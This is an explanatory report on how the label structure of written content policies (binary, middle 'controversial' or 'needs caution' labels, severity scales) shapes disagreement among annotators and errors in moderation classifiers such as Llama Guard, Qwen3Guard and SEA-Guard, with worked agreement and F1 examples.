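# How the category structure of written content policies shapes classifier and annotator errors

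## What is a category structure, and what kinds of error can it cause?

A content policy is a document in which a platform or an AI developer sets out what people may post, or what a model may produce, and how reviewers should decide. Such policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Much of that length is conditions and exceptions. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy, for example, sorts its prohibitions into four tiers by target and gives the most protection to children who are not public figures. It allows posts that repeat abuse in order to condemn it, and it forbids some remarks only if the person they are about reports them.

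A policy also determines, often implicitly, which answers a reviewer may give. Its category structure consists of how many labels there are, whether they are ordered, whether one post may carry several, and whether the annotator (the person or model that assigns the labels) may add a new one. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) calls this the annotation schema. Its examples include a choice between hateful and non-hateful, a set of four labels (abusive, hateful, normal, spam), and a scale from −3 for the worst abuse to 1. Working systems often combine several structures. OpenAI's moderation service for software developers returns a single yes-or-no flag and, for each of thirteen categories, a separate yes or no and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The categories overlap by design, since "harassment/threatening" is harassment that also includes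 violence or serious harm.

### From policy to decision

There are two ways to apply a policy to content. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes both from the standpoint of Spotify, where most of the team works. In the older one, policy staff turn the policy into detailed guidelines, which human annotators use to label a large set of examples. Engineers then train a classifier on those labels so that it can label new content by itself. The classifier never receives the policy text as input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it has to infer the rule from the differences between the examples on either side of it. It therefore inherits the annotators' mistakes and cannot learn a distinction that the labels did not record. For example, if annotators could choose only "safe" or "unsafe", the classifier cannot learn from their labels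 which unsafe posts were threats. Revising the policy is also slow because someone has to relabel the old examples, which Palla and colleagues note is often impractical.

In the newer approach, called policy-as-prompt, a developer gives a language model the policy and the content together, and the model returns a decision. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose and released a set of policies already written as prompts with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). In this approach, the category structure is part of the instruction or the output format. The guardrail in *LPG* (2026) labels content safe or unsafe and lists the numbers of any policy items it violates. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how Google's ShieldGemma converts the model's relative scores for "Yes" and "No" into a probability of violation and applies a threshold of 0.5.

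On this second route, the model applies the written policy directly, without learning it from a set of labelled examples. This makes changes quick, but a badly chosen phrase in the prompt affects every decision at once, whereas individual labelling mistakes in a large dataset partly average out. OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform its policy-reading model. The company uses both, with small, fast classifiers to select which content the slower model examines.

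### One rule in four structures

A short harassment rule, invented for illustration, shows what the choice of structure changes:

> Do not insult, threaten or sexually degrade a private person, and do not urge others to contact someone against their wishes. You may criticise what a person has done, and you may quote abuse in order to condemn it.

The rule stays the same in each row below. Only the question and the permitted answers differ.

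| Structure | Question to the annotator | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Does the post break the rule? | Violating; not violating |
| Graded | How severe is the harassment? | 0, none; 1, mild (a passing insult); 2, serious (sexual degradation, or urging unwanted contact); 3, extreme (a threat) |
| Multi-category | Which kinds of harassment does the post contain? Select all that apply. | Insult; threat; sexual degradation; urging contact; none |
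| Open-ended | What, if anything, does the post do to the person it concerns? | A description in free words, with a new category name if needed |

Suppose someone posts this about a local baker who has asked to be left alone: "Dana's bakery is a joke and so is she. Go and tell her." The binary label is "violating". The post gets a 2 on the graded scheme and both "insult" and "urging contact" on the multi-category scheme, while an open-ended annotator might write "mocks a baker and sends readers after her". All four annotators have understood the post in the same way, but their labels record different information about it. A platform that wants to hide insults and delete calls for unwanted contact can do so using the multi-category label, but not the binary one.

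A small change in the structure can also make annotators disagree. If the multi-category version allowed only one answer, they would have to choose between "insult" and "urging contact", and two careful annotators could choose differently even if they viewed the post the same way.

### Four sources of error

The simplest labeling error occurs when an annotator misreads the content, for example by taking a friend's teasing for an insult or missing a threat made through a private joke. Harassment is especially prone to this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes bullying as "highly personal by nature", which makes automatic detection harder and is one reason the company also relies on user reports. Some of these errors have little to do with skill. It may be impossible to tell from a remark about someone's appearance whether it is unwelcome. *Data Annotation as Measurement*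 (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses the term "impossibility" for cases where the item does not contain enough information to determine the label.

An annotator can also understand the content and misread the rule. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found a clear example in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged whether the chatbot's response was safe in the same 350 conversations. The researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators had systematically rated the whole exchange instead of the response, marking a conversation unsafe when the user wrote something harmful even if the chatbot answered safely. Language models make a comparable mistake with prompted policies. According to *LPG*, models that reason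 freely tend to skim the policy text and fall back on judgments from their earlier safety training.

In other cases the annotator understands both the content and the rule, but the rule does not decide the case. Under the example rule, "Dana is the worst baker in town" could be either an insult to a person or criticism of what she has done. Oesterling and colleagues found the same problem in DICES conversations where the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe and some annotators labelled them unsafe, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

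Finally, the policy may not cover the case. Suppose someone posts Dana's home address without comment. The post contains no insult, threat, sexual remark or call to contact her, but anyone who wrote a harassment rule would presumably want to catch it. A binary annotator has to answer "not violating", a graded annotator 0, and a multi-category annotator "none". Only the open-ended version lets the annotator record what happened. A policy can also cover the content but not allow the right answer, as when a post needs two labels and the scheme permits only one.

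Published lists classify the sources of error differently. According to *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Basile and colleagues (2021) traced disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and Uma and colleagues (2021) then added annotator error and an imprecise labelling scheme. Harvey and colleagues do not list missing categories separately. Their closest entry is ambiguity, and one of their remedies for it is to refine the set of labels. Like Oesterling and colleagues, they treat disagreements that come from annotators' own values as distinct. In practice, these are hard to tell apart from disagreements caused by unclear wording, because whoever clarifies the wording has to decide whose values the rule will follow.

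More training for annotators or classifiers can reduce the first two kinds of error. Annotators can learn slang and sarcasm, and they can learn to label the reply, not the question. If the post lacks the necessary context, annotators need to see the surrounding conversation or hear from the person targeted. If the rule is unsettled, the policy needs to change. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) likewise treats underspecified guidelines as a design flaw that clearer instructions can repair, although it deals with a different labelling task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

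Training annotators can also hide this problem without solving it. A team leader who tells everyone that "worst baker in town" counts as an insult will get consistent labels, but the leader has changed the policy without writing the change down, so a language model that receives only the written text will not have it. If the policy is missing a category, extra examples are likely to make the classifier's errors worse, because each new address that annotators mark "not violating" further trains the classifier to treat posting addresses as harmless.

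Misdiagnosing the cause of disagreement can also cost annotators their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear or impossible tasks. The cause of a disagreement can be hard to establish. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disagreements over the labelling of names of people, places and organisations, and attributed 10.5% of them to annotator error in an English sample, 41.5% in a Danish one and 67.2% in a Bavarian one. Yet many of the Bavarian "errors" would have been acceptable under some version of the English guidelines, so whether a label counts as an annotator's error depends on which guidelines apply.

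### Measuring accuracy and agreement

To count errors, researchers compare a classifier's labels with reference labels that they treat as correct. A false positive is permitted content that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two:

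F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% unsafe, so a system that flagged nothing would have been right 97.3% of the time. Bluesky's deployed system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on this sample, meaning that every post it flagged was a violation but it missed about seven in eight violations. Its F1 was only 0.22, but identifying which kind of error caused the low score requires looking at precision and recall separately.

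False positives, precision and recall are defined for yes-or-no outcomes. With a graded scheme, false positives can be counted only after someone chooses the level at which a platform removes content. In a multi-category scheme, each category has its own precision and recall.

Where no trusted reference exists, researchers usually measure whether annotators agree with each other. Suppose two annotators, A and B, apply the binary version of the harassment rule to 100 posts:

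| | B: violating | B: not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: not violating | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 posts, but they would agree on many even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

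where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance. Pe comes from the totals, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains: for each label, multiply the share of items to which A gave it by the share to which B gave it, then add the results. Here Pe is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a distant one.

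The same table doesn't show whether A or B is right, but it yields accuracy figures if one set of labels is treated as the truth. If A's labels are the truth, B has 15 correct flags, 10 false positives and 5 false negatives, which gives a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of about 0.67. If B's labels are the truth, A has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60.

Splitting one broad label into several rare ones can change kappa even if nobody judges the posts any differently, because chance agreement is high when violations are rare. If both annotators had marked 2 posts as violating, A alone 8 more and B alone another 7, they would still agree on 85 posts out of 100, but kappa would fall to about 0.13. Both Cohen's and Fleiss' versions also require each item to have exactly one label. For schemes with overlapping labels, Moons and Vandervieren calculate observed and chance agreement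 for each category and pool them into one figure.

High agreement is evidence that annotators apply a policy in the same way, but it doesn't show that they apply it correctly. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators may share a misunderstanding, or resolve an ambiguous instruction in the same wrong direction. Several of the ten researchers they interviewed knew this but pursued high agreement anyway because outsiders expect it. For example, two of the researchers on the Bluesky study independently labelled each post to create the reference labels, and reached a high kappa of 0.813. But neither was labelling as a Bluesky moderator, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that expert judgments would strengthen the benchmark.

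A missing category is the hardest error to find this way. Under the binary version of the rule, every conscientious annotator will label the post containing Dana's home address "not violating". The annotators agree perfectly, and a classifier that gives the same answer counts as correct.

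## What errors come from a two-way label, and does a third label help?

A binary scheme makes annotators turn a matter of degree into a yes or a no. Harassment, for example, ranges from a passing insult to a death threat, and the policy has to draw a line somewhere in that range. If the line is unclear, each annotator has to decide where it falls. Annotators rarely disagree about cases at either end of the range, but they often disagree about cases near the line. A simple model shows how much disagreement to expect.

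### A model of the threshold

Suppose every post has a true severity s, and the policy forbids everything above a threshold t. Annotators cannot observe s directly. Each forms an impression of it, equal to s plus a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and flags the post if the impression exceeds t. The probability of a flag is then

P(flag) = Φ((s − t) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the threshold into a probability. If two annotators work independently and each flags the post with probability p, the chance that one flags it and the other does not is 2p(1 − p).

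For a post exactly at the threshold, p is 0.5 and the annotators disagree half the time. For a post one σ below the threshold, p is about 0.16 and they disagree 27% of the time. At two σ below, they disagree 4% of the time.

Better training can shrink σ, which narrows the range of severities where annotators often disagree, but a post exactly at the threshold still splits them evenly. A majority vote of three annotators flags a post one σ below the threshold about 7% of the time, compared with 16% for a single annotator, but it still flags a post at the threshold half the time, so the reference label for that post is close to arbitrary. A classifier trained on such labels learns some of this noise, and a classifier tested against them loses points that a more accurate analysis of the posts could not have recovered.

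Suppose the policy adds a middle label, "borderline", for posts whose severity appears to lie between t − σ and t + σ. The table gives the chance that two annotators disagree under each scheme.

| True severity of the post | Two labels: any disagreement | Three labels: any disagreement | Three labels: one says safe, the other unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 50% | 48% | 5% |
| t − σ | 27% | 52% | 2% |
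| t − 2σ | 4% | 27% | 0.2% |

The third label makes errors milder but gives annotators a second boundary to disagree about. At the old threshold, they disagree almost as often as before, but nearly all their disagreements are now between "borderline" and one of the outer labels. Direct conflicts between safe and unsafe fall from 50% to 5%. A post at t − σ, which used to be fairly easy to label, now lies exactly on the boundary between safe and borderline, so disagreement about it rises from 27% to 52%.

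Whether a third label helps depends on how much damage a mild disagreement does compared with a direct conflict between safe and unsafe. If posts are spread evenly along the range of severity, the third label multiplies the number of disagreements by about 1.9 and removes about 91% of the direct conflicts. These effects cancel out if a mild disagreement does exactly half as much damage as a direct conflict, because there are then two boundaries that each cause half as much damage as the original one. So under this model a third label helps if mild disagreements do less than half as much damage, perhaps because borderline posts go to a second reviewer. It also helps if posts cluster around the old threshold.

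The benefit disappears if someone later converts "borderline" back into a yes or a no. Counting borderline posts as unsafe gives a binary scheme with its threshold at t − σ, and counting them as safe gives one with its threshold at t + σ. Annotators will split evenly over posts at the new threshold, just as they did at the old one. A company can still choose between the thresholds, which can help if its customers have different tolerances.

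The model simplifies by assuming that all annotators share one threshold, that their errors are independent, and that only severity makes a post hard to label.

### Two thresholds, one ranking

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at the chip maker Nvidia tested how moving the threshold affects a classifier. Annotators assigned exchanges between people and chatbots to categories of risk. They could also choose "Safe" or "Needs Caution", a label the team added so that ambiguous cases would not automatically count as unsafe. The team then trained two versions of Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, counting "Needs Caution" as unsafe in the training data for the "defensive" version and as safe for the "permissive" one. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the defensive policy as aiming to catch as many harmful inputs as possible and the permissive policy as aiming to avoid blocking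 too much.

Ghosh and colleagues scored both versions on F1 and on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). F1 measures the yes-or-no decisions at a single cut-off. AUPRC covers all possible cut-offs, so it reflects how well the model ranks violations above permitted content, regardless of which cut-off is chosen.

| Test set | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
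|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The two versions ranked content almost equally well on every test set. However, their F1 scores differed by up to nine points out of 100, and the version that scored higher on Aegis scored lower on the other two test sets. The threshold model predicts this pattern if the middle label changed the classifier's cutoff but not its ability to assess the content.

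The original Llama Guard, without the extra training, had an AUPRC of 0.930 on the Aegis test set but an F1 of 0.62. It ranked the content nearly as well as the retrained models did, though the comparison is imperfect because it used its own list of risks. A reader who saw only the F1 scores would probably conclude that it was much worse than the retrained models at recognising harm.

### How Qwen3Guard makes a "controversial" label

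The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a moderation model that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's response "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The written policy defines unsafe content as harmful in most scenarios, and controversial content as content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. A company can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

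The team had a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others generated and labelled by language models, but few of them were controversial. It therefore created most of that label from disagreements between classifiers:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two classifiers on A, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe examples, so that one ends up strict and the other loose.
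3. Have both classify every example in B. Where they agree, keep their shared answer. Where they conflict, label the example controversial.
4. Swap the halves, so that classifiers trained on B relabel A.

Training on one half and labelling the other prevents the classifiers from repeating memorised labels. The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct labelling errors, again working across two halves. This correction improved F1 by about half a point in strict mode and about one point in loose mode.

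The report contradicts itself about how the mix of training examples affects the classifier. In a preliminary experiment, the team doubled the share of safe examples and found that the model became more permissive, moving some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. But in describing the procedure, the team calls the classifier with extra safe examples "Strict" and says it tends to answer "unsafe", while calling the one with extra unsafe examples "Loose". The preliminary finding is more plausible, since a classifier trained on more safe examples usually answers "safe" more readily, so the names are probably swapped. The mistake would not affect the labels, because a case counts as controversial whenever the two classifiers disagree, whichever of them is the strict one. It could mislead someone who tried to build a strict classifier from the description.

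A larger concern is that the vote alone cannot distinguish examples that are controversial in the written policy's sense from other examples on which the classifiers disagree. In the threshold model, the two classifiers have different thresholds, and the examples labeled controversial are those that fall in between, where a change in the training mix flips the answer. Some will be controversial in the policy's sense because reasonable applications would treat them differently. Others may be examples that the classifiers handle poorly or that were mislabeled in the original data, though the correction step may remove some of these.

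### What the strict and loose scores show

The Qwen Team tested its Qwen3Guard models on seven public sets of English prompts, all with two-way reference labels. The table gives F1 scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a moderation model of similar size that scored highest among the competitors.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard |
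|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Switching from strict to loose mode raises the score on OpenAI Moderation by 12.5 points and lowers it on Aegis by 15.4. Only the treatment of the model's middle label changes between modes, so the benchmarks must use different thresholds for "unsafe", although each presents its labels as facts about safety. When a strict model flags a mildly worrying prompt, the flag counts as correct on Aegis but as a false positive on OpenAI Moderation. The modes hardly differ on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, because their prompts are mostly blatant requests for harm that any plausible threshold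 would count as unsafe.

Other moderation models have the same problem. The Qwen Team plotted the precision and recall of several and found that WildGuard, a two-way model, fits the Aegis benchmark well but is too restrictive for OpenAI Moderation. The team hypothesizes that some datasets label a doubtful prompt safe because the chatbot is expected to answer it safely, while others label it unsafe to stop the risk before the chatbot responds. This would explain why the benchmarks conflict more over prompts than over responses.

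The Qwen report gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0, which differs from the averages in the bottom row because the team took the score from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. The team discloses this in a note under its table, but the competing models got only one setting each. With a single setting throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 or 86.3, slightly behind PolyGuard. The 90.0 average assumes that the user always knows which mode suits the policy. This is realistic for a company that has examples of its own policy and chooses once, but it favors Qwen3Guard when models are being compared.

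The choice of mode matters much less for responses. The 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.6 in strict mode, 82.4 in loose mode and 83.9 with the better mode chosen for each benchmark. All three figures are above the best competitor's 79.9, so Qwen3Guard leads on responses whichever way one counts the middle label.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version with and without the controversial label, which is the most direct test of whether the label improves the classifier. On the prompt benchmarks, the model without it averages 85.8. The model with it averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, so the third label brought no gain when the mode was fixed. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises the three-label model's average to 89.4. On the three benchmarks where the modes differ most, the two-label model scores between the strict and loose modes, as it would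 if its threshold lay between theirs. On responses, strict mode beats the two-label model by about one point on average, but most of that gain comes from one test set of the reasoning text that models write before they answer.

The gap between strict and loose mode also varies by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode for English. Averaged over 30 less common languages, the scores are 83.9 and 43.9. Loose mode therefore scores 17 points lower than strict mode in English and 40 points lower in the other languages, which suggests that the model puts far more of the harmful prompts in those languages in its middle category. A company that chose loose mode after testing it only in English would get a much weaker filter in those languages.

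### Would moving the cut-off do the same job?

Many two-way classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and flag anything above 0.5. A company that wants a stricter or looser filter could move that cut-off without adding a third label. The Qwen Team's comparison tested the two-label model at only one setting, so an adjusted cut-off might have closed most of the gap.

There is some evidence that it would help. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation models on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two fine-tuned models, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest with a cut-off of around 0.1 and fell as the cut-off rose. The usual cut-off of 0.5 therefore understated how well these models could separate harmful from harmless content. But the cut-off made little difference for Gemma-3 27B, a general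 language model instructed to classify without fine-tuning for the task, which flagged too much at almost any setting.

The same study also found a reason to doubt that scores can replace a middle label. Its dataset includes items that human annotators had labelled "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The three models often scored these items close to 0 or 1, though the researchers had expected middling scores. If a borderline prompt has the same score as a bomb recipe, no cut-off can separate them.

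Moving the cut-off is worth trying first because it needs only a set of examples labelled under the company's own policy. A trained middle label is most likely to help when a model's scores cluster at the extremes, or when the model returns a word without a usable score. Neither *SEA-SafeguardBench* nor the Qwen report compares the two methods on the same model, so this is an inference.

### What does the middle label mean?

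The threshold model treats the middle label as a band of moderate severity. In practice annotators have other reasons for choosing it. Consider three posts about Dana, the baker from the earlier example:

- "Dana is a bit of an idiot." Everyone understands this post. It is an insult, and a mild one.
- "See you after closing, Dana." From a colleague this is harmless. From a stranger she has asked to leave her alone, it may be a threat.
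- A joke about Dana in local slang that the annotator only half understands. Someone from her town would know at once whether it was cruel.

An annotator with a middle label might use it for all three posts. It would mean that the first post, a mild insult, is moderately severe, that the second depends on context, and that the annotator is unsure about the third. A platform could hide the mild insult or leave it up with a warning, but it needs more context or a better-informed annotator before it acts on the other two.

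Published schemes tend to combine these meanings. *AEGIS2.0*, a follow-up dataset by Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), gives three reasons for its "Needs Caution" label. The label covers cases without enough context to determine whether they are safe, gives annotators an option when they are unsure, and allows for grey areas that different products may want to treat differently. Players of a video game, for instance, might accept dark humour that would be out of place in a business tool. The annotator instructions emphasise the second reason, directing annotators to choose "Needs Caution" if they are not sure whether a text is toxic.

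The human labels in *SEA-SafeguardBench* have a similar mixture. The written guideline defines "sensitive" content as content that might conflict with a person or group in the annotator's country without being harmful, such as a request for help with a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the Thai government. But four annotators labelled each item, and items without a clear majority also became "sensitive". So the label can mean either that the annotators agreed the content was sensitive or that they disagreed about which label to use. Agreement was high for "safe" and "harmful" but noticeably lower for "sensitive", which annotators confused with both other labels. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this partly to the rule for ties. Under the threshold model, another possible cause is that the middle label is the only one with a boundary on each side.

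*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a later project by much of the same team, replaced the human annotators with a language model because there were about 870,000 synthetic examples per language, too many to label by hand. The model assessed each example ten times, reasoning afresh each time and choosing one of five ordered answers: safe (0), safe to sensitive (0.25), sensitive (0.5), sensitive to harmful (0.75) or harmful (1). The average of the ten values is the example's harmfulness score. Scores below 0.33 become "safe", those above 0.66 become "harmful", and everything in between becomes "sensitive".

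Averaging the model's answers hides the difference between severity and doubt. An example scores 0.5 if the model answers "sensitive" all ten times, or if it answers "safe" five times and "harmful" five times. The first score reflects a consistent middle rating and the second reflects inconsistent answers, but both examples enter the training data with the same label. The score can also reflect dependence on context, because the model's instructions define a sensitive prompt as one that could cause harm "depending on cultural interpretation" or that touches on subjects such as politics, religion or gender.

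| Label | Written meaning | How an item gets the label | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Controversial" (Qwen3Guard) | Harmfulness depends on context, or applications disagree about it | Mostly through a conflict between a strict and a loose classifier | Context, severity near the threshold, or classifier error |
| "Needs Caution" (Aegis 2.0) | Ambiguous, or a grey area | Annotators choose it, including when unsure | Context, moderate severity or doubt |
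| "Sensitive" (SEA-SafeguardBench) | May upset a group but is not harmful | Annotators choose it, or reach no majority | Moderate severity or disagreement |
| "Sensitive" (SEA-Guard) | May cause harm depending on cultural interpretation, or touches on a delicate subject | Average of ten model judgments falls in the middle third | Context, moderate severity or doubt |

The SEA-Guard procedure produced useful training data. Averaging repeated judgments brought the labels closer to human severity ratings than a single judgment did, and the improvement levelled off at about ten judgments. Native speakers checked a sample and found about 92% of the safety labels correct. The models trained on this data also followed human severity ratings more closely than Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma did. But all the models, including SEA-Guard, still had trouble with items in the middle third, possibly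 because those items have little in common.

### The cost of mixing the meanings

The problem with a two-way label is easiest to see when a team converts a middle label back into a binary one. In the Aegis 2.0 data, "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of 29,048 human-labelled examples, about 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of them as safe when they trained their models, and left the stricter version for future work. As a result, annotators had marked more than a quarter of the human-labelled examples in the safe class as needing caution. "Safe" may be a reasonable label for a dark joke in a video game, but applying it to an exchange that annotators could not make out teaches the classifier to treat unclear content as safe. Because the team used the same mapping in all its experiments, its results don't show how much harm the mapping did.

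*SEA-SafeguardBench* has a middle label, "sensitive", but the moderation models it tests could answer only "safe" or "harmful". Tasawong and colleagues therefore counted sensitive prompts as safe, because a chatbot can still handle them with care, and sensitive responses as harmful, because the filter is the last check before a response reaches the user. In the part of the benchmark that uses the middle label, about half the prompts are sensitive, and so are about 85% of the responses counted as harmful. A model's score on harmful responses there depends largely on whether it flags content that the guideline describes as not harmful.

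A policy is also harder to improve when its middle category mixes moderate severity, missing context and doubt. Each has a different remedy, and the size of the category alone doesn't show which remedy to choose.

These projects collect much of the missing information and then discard it. Aegis 2.0 has at least three annotations for every item, so three votes for "Needs Caution" can be told apart from one vote each for safe, unsafe and "Needs Caution". SEA-Guard has ten judgments per example, and storing their spread alongside their average would distinguish ten answers of "sensitive" from an even split between "safe" and "harmful". Dependence on context is harder to recover from votes, because annotators may all agree that a post depends on who wrote it, or may each silently assume a different author. It probably needs its own question, such as "Would your answer change if you knew who wrote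 this?"

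## Do severity scales and risk scores reduce errors?

A severity scale extends the middle label to several ordered levels, or to a number from a model. The platform decides afterwards how severe content has to be before it acts, so it can tighten or relax its policy without relabelling anything. Researchers have also hoped that scales would produce better labels, because annotators would no longer have to answer yes or no when they are unsure about a post. There is fairly good evidence that scales make a policy easier to adjust, but much less that they make annotators or classifiers more accurate.

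### Two comparisons with human annotators

*Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study for MaNeCo, a collection of reader comments from a Maltese newspaper. Twenty-four annotators, mostly academics and students, labelled the same 15 comments. Twelve received the Maltese Criminal Code's definition of hate speech and answered yes or no for each comment. The other twelve answered narrower questions about whether the comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whom it targeted, and how it expressed the attitude, for example through an insult, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat. From these answers, the researchers inferred that a comment was hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

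The yes-or-no group had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and raw agreement of 76.8%, compared with 0.69 and 84.6% in the other group. This difference is small for a sample of 15 comments. If 12 annotators split evenly on two of the comments under one scheme and agreed unanimously on both under the other, average agreement would rise by about seven points.

The study also didn't test a severity scale. Assimakopoulos and colleagues deliberately left out intensity ratings, which they considered too subjective, and planned to place comments on a scale afterwards using the factual answers. The groups differed in more than the number of questions. The yes-or-no annotators each had to interpret a legal definition, while the researchers applied one fixed rule to everyone else's answers, which in effect gave all twelve the same threshold. The result is some evidence for asking concrete questions and using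 a rule to combine the answers.

Even that approach doesn't guarantee agreement. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) also divided the judgment into smaller questions, and had three crowd workers label each of 4,999 tweets. Workers' final verdicts matched their own earlier answers 94.5% of the time, but raw agreement between workers was 72%, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16. Kappa was low partly because hateful tweets were rare. MaNeCo's yes-or-no group had raw agreement only five points higher, but its kappa was far better because the researchers had picked a varied set of comments. The tweet study had no group that answered only yes or no, so it can't show whether the smaller questions helped.

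Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, did test a scale. They had crowd workers label the same 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma under three schemes, with at least three workers per tweet:

- **Binary:** does the tweet contain hate speech?
- **Rating:** five levels, from +1 (positive) through −1 (negative but polite) and −2 (insulting) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). The tweet's score is the average.
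- **Best-worst:** given four tweets, which is the most hateful and which the least? Each tweet appears in four different sets, and its score is the share of times workers picked it as most hateful minus the share of times they picked it as least hateful.

The researchers then converted the scores into yes-or-no labels at several cut-offs, trained the same simple classifier on each version, and tested each one on other tweets labelled the same way.

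| Scheme and cut-off | Share of tweets labelled hateful | F1 for hateful tweets | F1 averaged over both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 16% | 0.354 | 0.627 |
| Rating, −0.5 | 25% | 0.359 | 0.585 |
| Rating, −1.0 | 10% | 0.250 | 0.594 |
| Rating, −1.5 | 4% | 0.047 | 0.512 |
| Best-worst, 0 | 45% | 0.599 | 0.644 |
| Best-worst, 0.25 | 26% | 0.439 | 0.635 |
| Best-worst, 0.5 | 13% | 0.281 | 0.601 |
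| Best-worst, 0.75 | 4% | 0.060 | 0.518 |

Poletto and colleagues conclude that the classifier trained on rating-scale labels performed worst and the one trained on best-worst labels performed best. Their results support the comparison between these two. At cut-offs that label about a quarter of the tweets hateful, F1 for hateful tweets is 0.439 with best-worst labels and 0.359 with ratings. The advantage over binary labels is doubtful, because F1 rises with the share of positive examples. When 45% of tweets count as hateful, a classifier that flags every tweet scores 0.62, higher than the 0.599 reported for the best-worst classifier. The binary labels mark 16% of tweets as hateful, and both that share and the resulting F1 fall between those of two best-worst cut-offs, about where one would expect if the two schemes were equally good.

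The instructions differed too. In the binary task, workers read a definition of hate speech and a list of things that don't count, including slurs and offensive expressions. The rating task didn't use the term "hate speech" and put insulting tweets at −2, just short of incitement. No cut-off on that scale can reproduce the binary definition, since a slur that the binary task excludes may get the same rating as a tweet it counts as hate speech. Some of the rating scale's poor result may therefore come from its wording. Workers also took about twice as long over the ratings as over the binary labels, and best-worst labelling took the most time and cost the most money.

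### Anchoring the levels

Annotators can use a scale consistently only if they attach the same meaning to each level. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, tried to ensure this for chatbot responses by writing a separate description of each level for each of 11 topics, such as weapons, self-harm and invasion of privacy. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. Seven dimensions determine the level:

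- whether the intention is educational or malicious
- whether the response discusses, instructs or endorses
- whether it affects individuals or whole groups
- whether its harmfulness depends on context
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions
- whether it warns against the harm or supports it
- how graphic it is

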